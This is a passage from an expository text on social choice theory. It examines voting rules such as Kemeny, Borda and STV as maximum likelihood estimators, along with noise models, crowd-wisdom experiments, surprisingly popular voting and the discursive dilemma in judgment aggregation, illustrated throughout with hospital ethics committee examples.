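A proceduralist could accept all of these reasons, so the epistemic and procedural views can recommend the same rule for a collective ranking. They are less certain to agree if the committee only needs a winner.

### The best ranking and the best option

The hospital may not care about the order of the two schemes that it rejects. In that case, the top option of the most probable ranking, which is *a*, may not be the option most likely to be best. The probability that *a* is best is the probability of the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* plus the probability of the ranking *a*, *c*, *b*.

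With equal priors, the probability that *a* is best is proportional to *r*²⁵ + *r*¹⁶, and the probability that *b* is best is proportional to *r*²² + *r*²³. So *a* is more likely to be best if *p* is above about 0.56, and *b* is if *p* is lower. At *p* = 0.52, *b* is best with probability 40% and *a* with probability 37%, even though *a*, *b*, *c* is the most probable single ranking. The ballots are weak evidence about whether *p* is above 0.56, since under Condorcet's model these votes are only about 1.3 times as probable if *p* is 0.6 as they are if every member guesses.

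Option *b* is also the Borda winner, as expected when *p* is barely above one half. In that case *r* equals 1 plus some tiny amount *e*, and *r*^*s* is close to 1 + *s* × *e*, so we can compare options by the total number of agreements of the rankings that put each one first. This total is 25 + 16 = 41 for *a*, 22 + 23 = 45 for *b*, and 17 + 14 = 31 for *c*. Both rankings that put *a* first agree with all 14 pairwise votes for *a*, which make up its Borda score. They order *b* and *c* in opposite ways, so each of the 13 votes on that pair agrees with exactly one of them. The total for *a* is therefore 2 × 14 + 13 = 41, and the same sum with *b*'s score of 16 gives 45. Every option's total is twice its Borda score plus 13, so the option with the highest Borda score has the highest total.

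Young's general point about Borda is that the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best when voters are only slightly better than chance. As *p* approaches 1, the largest power of *r* outweighs all the others, so the option at the top of the most probable ranking is also the most likely to be best.

Condorcet objected to the Borda count with an example of 81 voters and three candidates. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. The Borda count elects Paul by 109 points to Peter's 101, which Condorcet thought absurd because Peter has a majority over each of the others. He thought Borda's method let votes about Jack decide between Peter and Paul, when those votes were irrelevant to that choice.

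But on Condorcet's own model those votes are relevant, because the best candidate has to be better than Jack too. If *p* is 0.51, then taken separately, the vote between Peter and Jack favors Peter by odds of less than 5 to 1, and the vote between Paul and Jack favors Paul by nearly 10 to 1. The 41 to 40 vote favors Peter over Paul by only 1.04 to 1. Paul is more likely than Peter to be the best candidate as long as *p* is below about 0.515. Above that, Condorcet is right that Peter should win.

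*A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proves that an estimate of the best option can even differ from the option that most voters rank first. Suppose seven committee members rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other six rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If *p* is below about 0.62, *b* is more likely than *a* to be best, because all 13 members rank *b* above *c*, whereas *a* beats each of the others by only one vote and could easily be the worst. Someone who takes the epistemic view can accept this result, but if the vote was meant to give everyone a fair say, it would be hard to defend to the seven members who ranked *a* first.

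*A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) extended Young's result to the choice of several options at once and to a broader class of noise models. For 13 voters and three options, its proof guarantees that the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best only if votes are so noisy that *p* is less than a trillionth above one half. But the Borda count also did well at much higher values of *p* in the paper's simulations. With ten voters, ten options and *p* = 0.55, it found the true best option much more often than the Kemeny rule did, and almost as often as the best possible method. At *p* = 0.6, its lead over the Kemeny rule was smaller.

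Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that, with enough voters, the top option in the Kemeny ranking is almost certain to be the same as the most probable best option, provided there is a true ranking and the model is right.

### Voters who hand in rankings

In Condorcet's model, each voter's comparisons are independent of one another, so they may form a cycle. With three options, this happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.6, nearly a quarter of voters would have no ranking to submit, whereas the committee members all submitted one.

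The statistician Colin Mallows published a model in 1957 that avoids this. If *d* is the number of pairs that a ballot and the true ranking order differently, then:

P(ballot | true ranking) = φ^*d* / *Z*

The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, and *Z* is the sum of φ^*d* over all possible ballots, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Almost every voter submits the true ranking when φ is close to 0, and all rankings are about equally likely when φ is close to 1.

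Mallows's model is equivalent to Condorcet's, except that a voter whose comparisons form a cycle discards them all and starts again. Its parameter φ equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, so a *p* of 0.6 gives a φ of two thirds. A voter then submits the true ranking of three options with probability 28% and its reverse with probability 8%.

Since *Z* is the same for every true ranking, the probability of all the ballots together is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements, so the most likely ranking is again the Kemeny ranking. The probabilities in the committee's table don't change either, because 1/φ equals *r*.

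### Is the Kemeny ranking too hard to compute?

Three options have only six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. There is probably no fast method that works in every case, because deciding whether any ranking has at most a given number of disagreements is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

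This describes the worst case, and it hardly matters to a committee. Young calls the calculation nearly trivial for six or fewer options. For more, a standard method is integer programming, which uses a variable for each ordered pair of options, equal to 1 if the first is ranked above the second and 0 otherwise, and forbids every cycle of three options. Fifty options need 2,450 variables, and Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij note that existing software can often handle thousands. The difficulty is more serious for a search engine combining rankings of many thousands of pages.

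Finding the option most likely to be best under Mallows's model is also hard in the worst case. It becomes easy if we accept that the truth itself may contain cycles, so that *a* might truly be better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a*. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that the probability of an option being best is then a product with one factor for each rival. If the option beats a rival by *w* votes, the factor is *r*^*w*/(1 + *r*^*w*), with *w* negative for a defeat. With three options, this method always picks the same winner as Mallows's model.

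### Close calls and clear cases

In Condorcet's model, every comparison is equally difficult. Yet a member of the drug committee is surely more likely to misjudge two schemes that are almost equally good than to confuse the best with the worst. Mohamed Drissi-Bakhkhat and Michel Truchon allowed for this in *Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation with Variable Probabilities* (2004) by letting voters' accuracy rise with the distance between two options in the true ranking. The most likely ranking can then differ from the Kemeny ranking, because the majority's preference between two options counts for more when the ranking being assessed puts them far apart.

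Let *p* be the probability that a voter orders two options correctly. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, found that the most likely ranking is always the Borda ranking when the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) is proportional to the distance between the two options in the true ranking. For instance, voters might be right 60% of the time about neighboring options (odds of 1.5 to 1) and 69% of the time about options two places apart (odds of 1.5² to 1).

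For the drug committee, votes comparing the top and bottom options of a ranking then count double. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* scores 8 + 11 + 2 × 6 = 31, and *b*, *a*, *c* scores 5 + 6 + 2 × 11 = 33, the highest of the six possible rankings. So even the best estimate of the whole ranking can match Borda's ranking rather than Kemeny's, and the assumption behind this estimate is at least as plausible as Condorcet's.

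Distance in a ranking is still a crude measure of difficulty, since neighbors can be nearly tied or far apart in merit. Random utility models replace it with a hidden score for each option. A voter perceives each score with some random error and ranks the options by what she perceives. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, point out that this removes two faults of Condorcet's model at once. Differences in strength affect how often voters err, and no voter can have cyclic preferences, because she is ordering numbers. (Mallows's model also prevents cyclic ballots, but *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) notes that it is not a random utility model.)

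The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927. In the simplest version of his model, the errors are independent and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ. If option *i* has the hidden score θᵢ, then:

P(*i* above *j*) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / (σ√2))

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when two options have equal scores, and it approaches 1 as the gap between their scores widens.

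The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo devised in 1928 to rate chess players and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives each option a positive worth π, the exponential of its score:

P(*i* above *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if drug schemes *a*, *b* and *c* had worths of 3, 2 and 1, a voter would put *a* above *b* with probability 3/5, *b* above *c* with probability 2/3, and *a* above *c* with probability 3/4. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) report in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that, in practice, the model usually gives results very similar to those of Thurstone's model.

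The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. A voter picks her top option with probability proportional to its worth, then picks the next in the same way from those that remain, and so on. With the same worths, she submits the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. A random utility model gives the same probabilities if its errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-shaped distribution. The Plackett–Luce model also implies that the relative chance of choosing one option over another does not depend on what else is available, which the psychologist Duncan Luce made an axiom in 1959.

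To estimate the worths, a statistician finds the values that would make the observed comparisons most probable. For Bradley–Terry, these are the values at which each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If voters compare every pair equally often, an option with more wins must have a higher worth. The number of wins an option has across all ballots is its Borda score, so the estimated order is the Borda order. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) credits this theorem to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) and warns that it may fail if some pairs come up more often than others.

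The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the drug committee's comparisons, therefore ranks *b* first, then *a*, then *c*. It estimates that a voter puts *b* above *a* about 55% of the time, although only five of the 13 members did so. The model can depart from the majority because it treats a cycle as no evidence about which option is better. Whatever the options' worths, a voter's three comparisons are as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. A Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each option's total wins, whereas the Kemeny rule breaks the committee's cycle at its weakest majority.

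With enough data, researchers can test which noise model describes voters best. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia compared random utility models on rankings from a public election and on people's rankings of types of sushi. Models with normal errors fitted both datasets better than Plackett–Luce, except when the sample was small. Thirteen ballots on a single moral question are far too few for this kind of test.

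## How well do voting rules find the truth when the errors are unknown?

Condorcet started from an assumption about how voters make mistakes and looked for the rule that suits it. An ethics committee probably has a rule already, but nobody knows what mistakes its members tend to make. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, started from the rule instead and asked whether any noise model makes its result the maximum likelihood estimate.

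The noise model must meet two conditions. Given the correct outcome, the votes are independent, and every voter has the same probabilities of error. Without independence, the question becomes trivial because every rule qualifies. For any rule, there is a model in which the profiles that would mislead it never occur, but real voters would have to coordinate their mistakes to fit such a model.

### Merging two committees

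Suppose two groups vote on the same question, and a rule gives the same outcome *s* for both. If the rule always picks the maximum likelihood estimate, it must also give *s* when the groups merge. Since the votes are independent given the correct outcome:

P(all votes | *s*) = P(first group's votes | *s*) × P(second group's votes | *s*)

Each factor on the right is at least as large for *s* as for any other outcome, so the same is true of their product. If a rule gives *s* for each group but something else for the merged group, the rule is not a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model of this kind.

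The single transferable vote, or STV, fails this test as a way of choosing a winner. STV drops the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those ballots to their next choices, and repeats this until one option remains. Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexample has two groups of 13 voters, which we can think of as the ethics committees of two hospitals.

| Members | First hospital | Second hospital |
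|---|---|---|
| 6 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *c*, *a*, *b* |
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *b* | *b*, *a*, *c* |

In the first hospital, *c* drops out and its three votes go to *a*, which beats *b* by 7 to 6. In the second, *b* drops out and *a* beats *c* by 7 to 6. But if the hospitals merge their committees, *b* and *c* have nine first places each and *a* has eight, so *a* drops out first.

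STV passes if the outcome is a whole ranking. The two hospitals are no longer a counterexample, because they agree on the winner but not on the ranking, which is *a*, *b*, *c* in one and *a*, *c*, *b* in the other. When two groups agree on the ranking, the same option has the fewest first places in both groups in each round. It therefore has the fewest in the merged group too, so the merged group produces the same ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm also construct a noise model for STV rankings, but it is hard to believe. With three options, voters who put the worst one first must be so rare that a single such ballot outweighs any number of ballots that only put the second-best option above the best. How rare they must be depends on the number of voters, and it is odd for one person's errors to depend on how many people vote.

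The Kemeny rule also passes the test for rankings but not for winners. The original drug committee's Kemeny ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*. Suppose another committee has 19 members: seven rank the options *a*, *c*, *b*, six rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, and six rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. Its Kemeny ranking is *a*, *c*, *b*, so *a* wins in both committees. But among all 32 members, *b* beats each of the other options by 17 to 15, so *b* comes first in the combined Kemeny ranking.

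Conitzer and Sandholm's results for the common rules are as follows.

| Rule | How it orders the options | Estimate of the winner? | Estimate of the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and other points systems | By points for each place on a ballot | Yes | Yes |
| STV | By order of elimination | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | By how far down the ballots one must count before a majority includes the option | No | No |
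| Copeland | By pairwise wins minus pairwise defeats | No | No |
| Maximin | By each option's worst pairwise result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | By accepting pairwise majorities from the largest down and skipping any that contradict earlier ones | No | No |

Conitzer and Sandholm show that points systems qualify by making a ballot's probability proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the truly best option. The product over all ballots is then proportional to 2 raised to that option's total score, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be the best.

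Writing the model down shows what it assumes. In the model for the Borda count with three options, a voter ranks the best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. In the model for plurality, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so a voter who doesn't rank the best option first is as likely to rank it last as second. Given the drug committee's ballots, *b* is four times as likely as *a* to be the best option under the Borda model, but *a* is twice as likely as *b* under the plurality model. Each rule gives the maximum likelihood estimate under its own model, so a committee that finds the plurality model implausible has a reason not to use plurality.

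### What the label of estimator justifies

Pivato (2011) settled the general case in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*. The paper uses "scoring rule" broadly, for any rule under which each vote gives points to every possible outcome and the outcome with the most points wins. The outcomes may be whole rankings, so the Kemeny rule is a scoring rule, because a ballot gives each ranking one point for every pair of options that both put in the same order.

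Pivato proved that scoring rules are exactly the rules that always pick the most probable outcome under some noise model and some prior probabilities. To give a maximum likelihood estimate, which treats all outcomes as equally probable beforehand, a scoring rule must also be balanced, meaning that the sum of e^(points) over all possible ballots is the same for every outcome. The Borda count meets this condition because every option occupies each place on the same number of possible ballots.

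The proof uses the fact that logarithms turn products into sums. The logarithm of a ballot's probability under a noise model can serve as its points, and conversely, e^(points) can serve as the probability after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the points are balanced, the rescaling is the same for every outcome and does not affect which one wins. Otherwise, the prior has to correct for the differences in rescaling.

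That prior can be strange. Suppose 500 voters each estimate a number on a scale from −1 to 1, with errors that become exponentially rarer with distance and average about a tenth of the scale's length. Estimates can't go beyond the ends of the scale, so when the truth is near one end, the votes lean toward the middle. The median does not correct for this. By Pivato's formula, treating the median as the most probable answer amounts to assuming beforehand that the truth is about 95% likely to lie in the middle fifth of the scale. With more voters, the assumed range is narrower, even though the question is the same.

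So the theorem guarantees only that some noise model fits, and Pivato warns that it may not be a plausible one. The theorem also doesn't show how reliable the result is. If a noise model looks the same for every outcome, raising all its probabilities to the same power and rescaling them gives another model with the same maximum likelihood estimates. The estimates are therefore the same whether voters are nearly guessing (a low power) or almost always right (a high power).

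The mathematics does not favor the epistemic view of voting either. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities to votes, if and only if it is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. One person can read the rule's points as logarithms of probabilities, and another can read the same points as benefits to the voters. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) compares the estimator reading with a third, in which voting is a search for the nearest consensus. The Kemeny rule fits both. The fact that a committee's rule is an estimator therefore doesn't show that its votes are evidence about a moral truth.

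### How many votes does a rule need?

A voting rule may work well without being the best estimator under any noise model. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many votes each rule needs to recover the whole true ranking with a given probability when the ballots follow Mallows's model.

The Kemeny rule, with a random choice between tied rankings, needs no more votes than any other rule. But a small committee can still often get the ranking wrong, because the Kemeny ranking can be right only if the majority is right about every pair of options next to each other in the true ranking. If *p* is 0.6, the majority of a 13-member committee is right about any one such pair 77% of the time, so no rule is guaranteed to recover the whole ranking more often than that.

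Copeland, ranked pairs and several other rules do almost as well as Kemeny when there are many options. Whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking without cycles, these rules return it. The number of votes they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, and no rule can improve on that rate. By a standard bound, with a *p* of 0.6, about 205 votes are enough for 95% accuracy with three options, 340 with ten, and 575 with a hundred. (The bound is cautious, and fewer votes would normally do.)

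Caragiannis and colleagues show that, for the Borda count, a number of votes that grows roughly with the square of the number of options is enough. Plurality needs exponentially many, because it can't rank the two worst options until somebody puts one of them first. With 20 options and a *p* of 0.6, the second-worst option comes first on about one ballot in 4,400 and the worst on one in 6,600.

This almost reverses the results of the merging test. Plurality passes that test for both winners and rankings but is very bad at recovering a long ranking. Copeland and ranked pairs fail it for both but recover a long ranking almost as well as possible.

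These figures all depend on Mallows's model, so Caragiannis and colleagues also looked for rules that work under many models. They required only that a rule become almost certain to find the true ranking as the number of voters grows without limit. Suppose that a ballot is less probable the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order. Then the standard is met by every rule that adopts the majority's ordering of each pair whenever those orderings contain no cycle. It is also met by every rule that ranks one option above another if more voters put it first, more put it in their top two, and so on down the ballot. Borda, plurality and Bucklin all do this. Both results also hold if a ballot's error is measured by how far the options have moved from their true places, using either the total distance or the largest single move.

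No rule can belong to both families. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with 11 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 2 | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| 3 | *b*, *c*, *a* |
| 2 | *c*, *a*, *b* |

The majorities give the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*. But *b* has more first places than *a* (5 to 4) and is in more voters' top two (9 to 8), so every rule that respects positions returns *b*, *a*, *c*. The two families of rules would almost certainly agree if there were enough voters, but that doesn't help in deciding which family to trust when there are only 11 voters.

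A rule that is even safer with many voters can be useless in a small group. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *Modal Ranking*, studied the rule that picks the complete ranking submitted by the most voters. It is the only rule in a large family that, given enough voters, finds the truth under every noise model they count as reasonable. For the drug committee it gives *a*, *b*, *c*, which six members submitted. But with ten options and a *p* of 0.6, only about one ballot in 4,200 would match the true ranking, so 13 members would probably submit 13 different rankings.

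### Which mistakes are worse?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues use a loss function to specify how bad each decision would be under each possible truth. They start with prior probabilities, update them on the ballots by Bayes' rule, and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which all outcomes are equally probable beforehand and every wrong answer is equally bad.

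The choice of loss function can change the drug committee's decision. Suppose that the six possible rankings are equally probable before the vote and that *p* is 0.6. Option *a* is the best with probability 56%, and *b* with probability 41%. If the hospital only wants to maximize its chance of choosing the best option, it should choose *a*. But *a* is the worst option with probability 25%, compared with 4% for *b*. If the loss is the number of places the chosen option is below the top, the expected loss is 0.69 for *a* and 0.63 for *b*, so the hospital should choose *b*.

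The two cases have the same votes and the same noise model, but they differ in how much worse it is to adopt the worst scheme than the second best. On a moral question, judging that difference is also a moral judgment, and the committee would have to make it before the vote, perhaps by another vote.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested rules that pick the option most likely to be best against the usual standards of social choice. These rules treat all voters alike and all options alike, and a winning option never loses because a voter ranks it higher. But they can reject a majority's first choice, as in the earlier case of seven members against six. They also fail the merging test, because two groups that each choose the same single winner can produce a tie when they merge.

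The rules with the best chance of finding the best option fail a test for estimators because the test assumes that votes are independent given which option is best. Under Mallows's model the votes are not independent, because the order of the remaining options is still unknown and affects every ballot. Failing the test for winners is therefore weak evidence against a rule, and so is Kemeny's failure with the committees of 13 and 19.

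### Puzzles and dots

Testing voting rules on real errors requires questions with known answers. For *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013), Mao, Procaccia and Chen gave two ranking tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In one, workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by how few moves they were from the solution. In the other, they ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The picture with the fewest had 200 dots, and each of the others had between 3 and 9 more than the one before it. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings of each set, or about 3,200 rankings per task.

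Mao and colleagues drew random groups of ten voters from these rankings and compared plurality, Borda, Kemeny, maximin and a rule that fits Thurstone's random utility model. They had already made the same comparison with simulated voters who followed Condorcet's or Thurstone's model. In the simulations, plurality was consistently the worst at finding the top item, and Borda was nearly always the best of the simple rules.

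With real people, Borda was consistently among the rules that missed the top item most often, and plurality was never the worst. Depending on the rule and the difficulty, groups missed the top item in roughly 10% to 50% of cases, compared with 75% for random guessing. For the whole ranking, the results were closer to the theory. Plurality and maximin made noticeably more mistakes than the other three rules, and none of those three was clearly the best. The number of wrong pairs ranged from about 0.6 to 1.8 out of six.

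Both standard noise models were therefore poor guides to choosing a winner, even on these simple tasks. This is not very surprising for the puzzles, because the workers were so unequal. Most compared the puzzles in their heads, but a few wrote programs to solve them. The result for the dots is more troubling, since workers seemed able to do little more than look at the pictures. Perhaps people took more care over the top item than over the rest, so that the lower places on their ballots added mostly noise, but the experiment did not test this.

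Two later studies used the same data to see how much better a tailor-made rule could do. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, kept only each worker's top two items and treated them as approvals. They compared a simple count of approvals with a maximum likelihood rule that had learned the workers' actual error pattern from 90% of the sets. They tested both on the remaining 10% and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The two methods found the top item between about 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the difficulty, and the trained rule gained at most 4.5% in accuracy. When voters approve a fixed number of options, then, counting approvals loses little. (Under Mallows's model it loses nothing.)

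In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) use no noise model. They assume only that the ballots get at most *t* pairs of alternatives wrong on average, however the errors are spread among the voters. Any ranking that differs from the ballots by more than *t* pairs on average therefore cannot be the truth. Any two remaining rankings differ from each other by at most 2*t* pairs, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their average distances from the ballots. Their rule returns the ranking that minimizes the greatest distance to any remaining ranking, so the result is at most 2*t* pairs from the truth. For many values of *t*, no rule can guarantee much better.

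On the drug committee's ballots, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* differs from the ballots on an average of 1.08 pairs, *b*, *c*, *a* on 1.23, and *b*, *a*, *c* on 1.31. If *t* is 1.25, only *a*, *b*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a* could be true. They differ from each other on two pairs, but *b*, *a*, *c* differs from each of them on only one, so the rule returns *b*, *a*, *c*. Under that assumption, this ranking must be wrong, but on only one pair. A hospital that fears a large mistake might reasonably accept it.

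On the puzzles and dots, this rule produced rankings with clearly fewer wrong pairs than any of 11 established rules, including Borda and Kemeny. However, the researchers gave it the true average error of each set of ballots, which they calculated from the correct answers. The rule still did better than the others when the error was moderately overestimated, but an underestimate could remove its advantage.

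### When the minority is right

All of these methods rely on errors that more or less cancel out. If most voters share a mistake, as when they have all read the same misleading report, no rule that uses only their answers is likely to correct it. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for such cases in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

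Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. Few people in either group predict many "no" votes, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted.

A small model shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people will have evidence for "yes" if the answer is yes, and that 60% will have it even if the answer is no. Both answers are equally probable at first. People with evidence for "yes" should put the probability of yes at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and people with evidence for "no" should put it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Everyone votes for the answer their evidence supports, so "yes" wins a majority whichever answer is correct.

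The method tells the two cases apart by comparing the vote with the voters' predictions. Nobody is certain of the answer, so everyone predicts a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The "yes" voters predict 78% and the "no" voters 66%. If the true answer is no, 60% vote yes, which is below both predictions, so the method picks "no". If the true answer is yes, 90% vote yes, which is above both, so it picks "yes".

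Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made about 21% fewer errors than simple majority voting. Hadi Hosseini and colleagues extended it to rankings in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021). Predicting every ranking that others might submit would be too demanding, so they asked people for partial votes and predictions. In their experiments, the method beat the usual voting rules even with only a little information about people's predictions.

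The method still needs some voters to be better informed than the rest, and all voters to have a reasonable idea of how others would vote if each answer were true. If all 13 committee members believe the misleading report and none doubts it, asking for predictions will not help.

The second requirement is a serious problem for moral questions. People may underestimate support for a view because it is embarrassing to express. If most committee members privately have some sympathy for the lottery but nobody mentions it in meetings, the lottery could be surprisingly popular on a secret ballot. That result would reflect the members' silence and would be no evidence that a lottery is right. Cranks and moral reformers who see further than their contemporaries both expect to be outvoted, so that expectation is not evidence of moral insight either.

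### Questions without an answer key

Mao and colleagues knew how many dots were in each picture, so they could tell that plurality did better than the theory predicted. If the hospital ran the same experiment with its drug schemes, it would learn how often the rules disagree, but not which of them was right. It can't assume the results for dots apply, because a rule's success depends on the pattern of errors, and nobody has shown that people misjudge moral questions in the way they misjudge pictures. The refinements are no easier to apply, because Procaccia and Shah's rule was trained on sets whose true order was known, and the rule that beat 11 others needed an estimate of the average error.

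A researcher could still fit a noise model to moral ballots and check how well it predicts new ones. A good fit would show that the ballots cluster around some ranking, but they might cluster because the voters grew up in the same culture. Random utility models also fit people's rankings of sushi, though hardly anyone thinks sushi has a true ranking.

Even if there is a true ranking, a researcher can't tell from the ballots alone whether voters tend toward it or away from it. Suppose the true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c* and each voter orders any two options correctly with probability 0.6. The ballots would follow the same pattern if the true ranking were *c*, *b*, *a* and each voter were right with probability 0.4. This is true for any number of voters, so more ballots would not help. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs some other reason to think that people are better than chance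 at moral questions.

Some of the committee's judgments can be checked. Its members might predict how many patients will survive under each scheme, and the hospital could compare their predictions with what happens. That would be worth doing, because some disagreements about the schemes are disagreements about their effects. But a member who predicts survival perfectly may still be wrong about whether saving the most patients matters more than treating the sickest first.

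## What if the moral questions are logically connected?

A verdict about what a hospital ought to do usually depends on other judgments, some about facts and some about what matters. Suppose the hospital also has a research ethics board of three, which decides whether doctors may test new treatments on patients. Under its rules, a trial is permissible if and only if its benefit is large and its risk is acceptable. The members judge one proposed trial as follows.

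| Member | Is the benefit large? | Is the risk acceptable? | Is the trial permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma. With three premises, the vote against the conclusion can even be unanimous. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who will give up a pay raise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. If each worker rejects a different premise, two of the three accept each premise, but all three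 vote against the purchase.

The premises can include a value as well as a fact. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, retells Jon Elster's account of the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether to have two chambers. The moderates wanted to stabilize the regime and thought a second chamber would do it. The reactionaries also thought it would, but didn't want stability. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would reduce it. The three groups were about equal in size, so a majority wanted stability and a majority thought a second chamber would bring it. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion, and rejected the second chamber.

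Judgment aggregation is the study of rules that combine people's yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements. Rankings are a special case. Someone who ranks the drug schemes *a*, *b*, *c*, in that order, accepts the statements "*a* is better than *b*", "*b* is better than *c*" and "*a* is better than *c*". In the drug committee's cycle, majorities accept three statements that are inconsistent with one another.

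### Why no rule can treat every statement alike

List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for such rules, which resembles Arrow's theorem for rankings. It assumes at least two members and an agenda with at least two separate statements, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of judgments that the members could rationally hold.
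- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts every statement on the agenda that follows from those it has accepted).

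The proof is short for the board of three. Anonymity and systematicity imply that whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many members accept it. Exactly two members accept each of these statements: the benefit is large, the risk is acceptable, and the trial is not permissible. The group must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the trial is permissible. But this entails that the benefit is large, which the group has rejected.

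Giving up anonymity alone doesn't help much. According to List, he and Franz Dietrich later proved that the only consistent rules left are those that always copy one member's judgments or always reverse them.

Majority voting can also avoid inconsistency when opinions are less varied. It is consistent if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. The member in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as hers. The ethics board cannot form such a line, because each of its three members is alone in her view of one statement and would have to stand at an end, but only two can.

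The board could also require more than a two-thirds majority before it accepts anything. With three members, that means unanimity. In this case the board would have no view on the benefit, the risk or the trial, so researchers who need an answer wouldn't get one.

The remaining condition is systematicity. In premise-based voting, the board votes on the benefit and the risk and infers the verdict, so it approves the trial. In conclusion-based voting, it votes only on whether the trial is permissible, so it rejects the trial and takes no collective view of the reasons. Pettit favors premise-based voting because it puts the reasons on record, where people can challenge them.

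### Which procedure is right more often?

Suppose both premises are true, and each of three members judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, independently of her other judgment and of everyone else's. A majority is then right about a given premise with probability 0.784, by the calculation behind the jury theorem. Premise-based voting gives the right answer only if both majorities are right, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784, or about 0.61.

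With conclusion-based voting, a member votes for the trial only if she gets both premises right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three members vote for it is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or about 49%. So members who are competent on each premise can be worse than chance on the conclusion.

A larger board widens the gap. With 13 members, premise-based voting is right 88% of the time and conclusion-based voting 47%. With 1,001 members, premise-based voting is almost certain to be right, while conclusion-based voting is right only about 26% of the time, and that figure shrinks toward zero as the board grows. But a competence of 0.7 is just below the square root of one half, about 0.707. Above that threshold, each member is right about the conclusion more often than not, and a large board will reach the right verdict by either method. With three premises,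 the threshold rises to about 0.794.

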